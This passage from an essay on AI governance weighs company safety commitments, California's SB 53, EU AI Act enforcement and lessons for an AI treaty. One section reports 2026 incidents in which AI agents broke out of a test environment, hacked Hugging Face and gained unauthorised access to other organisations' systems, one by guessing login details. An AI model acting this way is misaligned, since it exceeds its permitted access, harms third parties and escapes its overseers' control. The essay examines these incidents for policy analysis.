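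A low score may also mean that a promise hardly applied. The first companies to sign made commitments only about models more powerful than any then available, and several later signatories, such as Adobe and Salesforce, did not mainly develop frontier models. Apple had signed only five months before the search ended.

High scores are just as hard to interpret. The six best companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of advanced AI, and early signatories tended to score higher than late ones. These companies may have scored well because they already had large safety teams. The same selection effect makes treaties look more powerful than they are. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, which would help separate compliance from effectiveness.

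### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more specific promises, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. In it, the company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and it would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

By the end of 2025, about 12 of the 20 companies had published the kind of framework they had promised. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the summit, then missed its own deadline for a final version and published one in August 2025.

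The promise not to develop a model is more important and much harder to check, since each company sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Some companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, as long as it says so publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

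Both companies announced their changes, so neither was cheating covertly. OpenAI's clause resembles the repeated-game policy of holding back until the other side races. Such a policy can discourage a rival from racing, but it also means that one reckless developer could release all the others from their promises. Suppose that each of five companies has a 10% chance in a given year of abandoning its safeguards for reasons of its own. If each has a clause that lets it follow the first to do so, there is a 41% chance that none of the promises will still bind by the end of the year.

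### Rules with penalties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company with $20 billion in yearly sales.

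In an early dispute under the law, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the text was ambiguous. The accusation doesn't prove a breach, but the case shows a weakness in laws that make companies follow their own rules, since each company writes its rules and can interpret them in its own favor.

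The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, but xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign. Mätzler points out that refusing isn't a violation, because developers can show compliance in other ways.

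The AI Office faced its first real test when several companies failed to contain their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. In September Google said its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after guessing login details it believed it was allowed to use (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

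Nothing suggests that the companies ordered these attacks, and they disclosed them, although Hugging Face could have made them public anyway. The companies had lost control of what their systems were doing, a problem that older treaties rarely had to address. A missile doesn't leave its silo without orders, so negotiators mostly had to worry about what governments intended. But an AI developer could sincerely promise to keep a model inside its laboratory and still fail to do so.

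OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This account comes from *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which drew it from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

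*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the incidents took place during tests. But it also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption applies, companies could do some of their most dangerous work outside the Commission's authority, because a developer may use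 its strongest model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. No court has ruled on the allegation yet. The suit shows that a government will act against a leading developer based on its own territory, but it came four months after the attack was disclosed, and a final judgment could take years.

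Whether penalties like these would deter a company depends on how much it gains by breaking the rules. The largest European fine is 3% of yearly sales, or about 11 days' worth. Suppose that skipping a safety step lets a company release a model early and earn an extra 2% of its yearly sales. The fine would then deter it only if the chance of paying the full amount is at least two thirds. Losing access to the European market would be a stronger threat. A company that makes a fifth of its sales there would lose 5% of its yearly sales in three months. But European businesses and hospitals that relied on the model would lose access to it, which may make the Commission reluctant to use this power.

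### From routine rules to a race

Missing an administrative deadline is weak evidence about how a government would behave when power is at stake. Suppose we initially think a government is equally likely to keep or break a costly AI agreement. Suppose also that governments that would keep the agreement meet 40% of their administrative deadlines, and those that would break it meet 30%. Missing one deadline then lowers the chance that the government would keep the agreement only from 50% to about 46%, while meeting one raises it to about 57%.

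The record is better evidence about governments' capacity to comply. EU states had a year to choose their AI authorities, and two thirds hadn't finished more than ten months after the deadline. The MIRI draft would give states 120 days to register all their large groups of chips, which is a harder job. Governments might work much faster if they were frightened, and the United States and China have larger bureaucracies than most EU members. But a state that signed in good faith could easily miss the deadline, and a suspicious rival would have to decide whether it was slow or hiding something. Preparing the registers and hiring the inspectors before signing would reduce that danger.

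The cases that most resemble a race are those where a rule conflicted with a competitive goal. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally because its rivals were still training. The Pentagon punished Anthropic, one of its suppliers, rather than accept two limits that the Pentagon said it had no plans to cross. Both acted openly, and neither is known to have broken a rule in secret, though a successful secret breach wouldn't appear in the record.

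Governments may be less open about escaping an AI treaty than governments and companies are about escaping their own rules. A legislature can postpone its own law and a company can rewrite its own policy, so they have little reason to cheat in secret. But a state can't rewrite a treaty alone. If it wants to escape a limit and its rival won't agree to a change, it has to either withdraw, which warns the rival, or cheat. Domestic rules are therefore better evidence of how strong the pressure to escape a treaty would be than of how a state would do it.

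Competition doesn't always push companies towards looser rules. Soares reports that seven months after Anthropic weakened its policy, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. They can back it without acting on it, so a better test will be whether one of them slows down when it has a stronger model ready and a rival has just overtaken it. A comparable test for the Commission would be whether it restricts a model that millions of Europeans already use at work.
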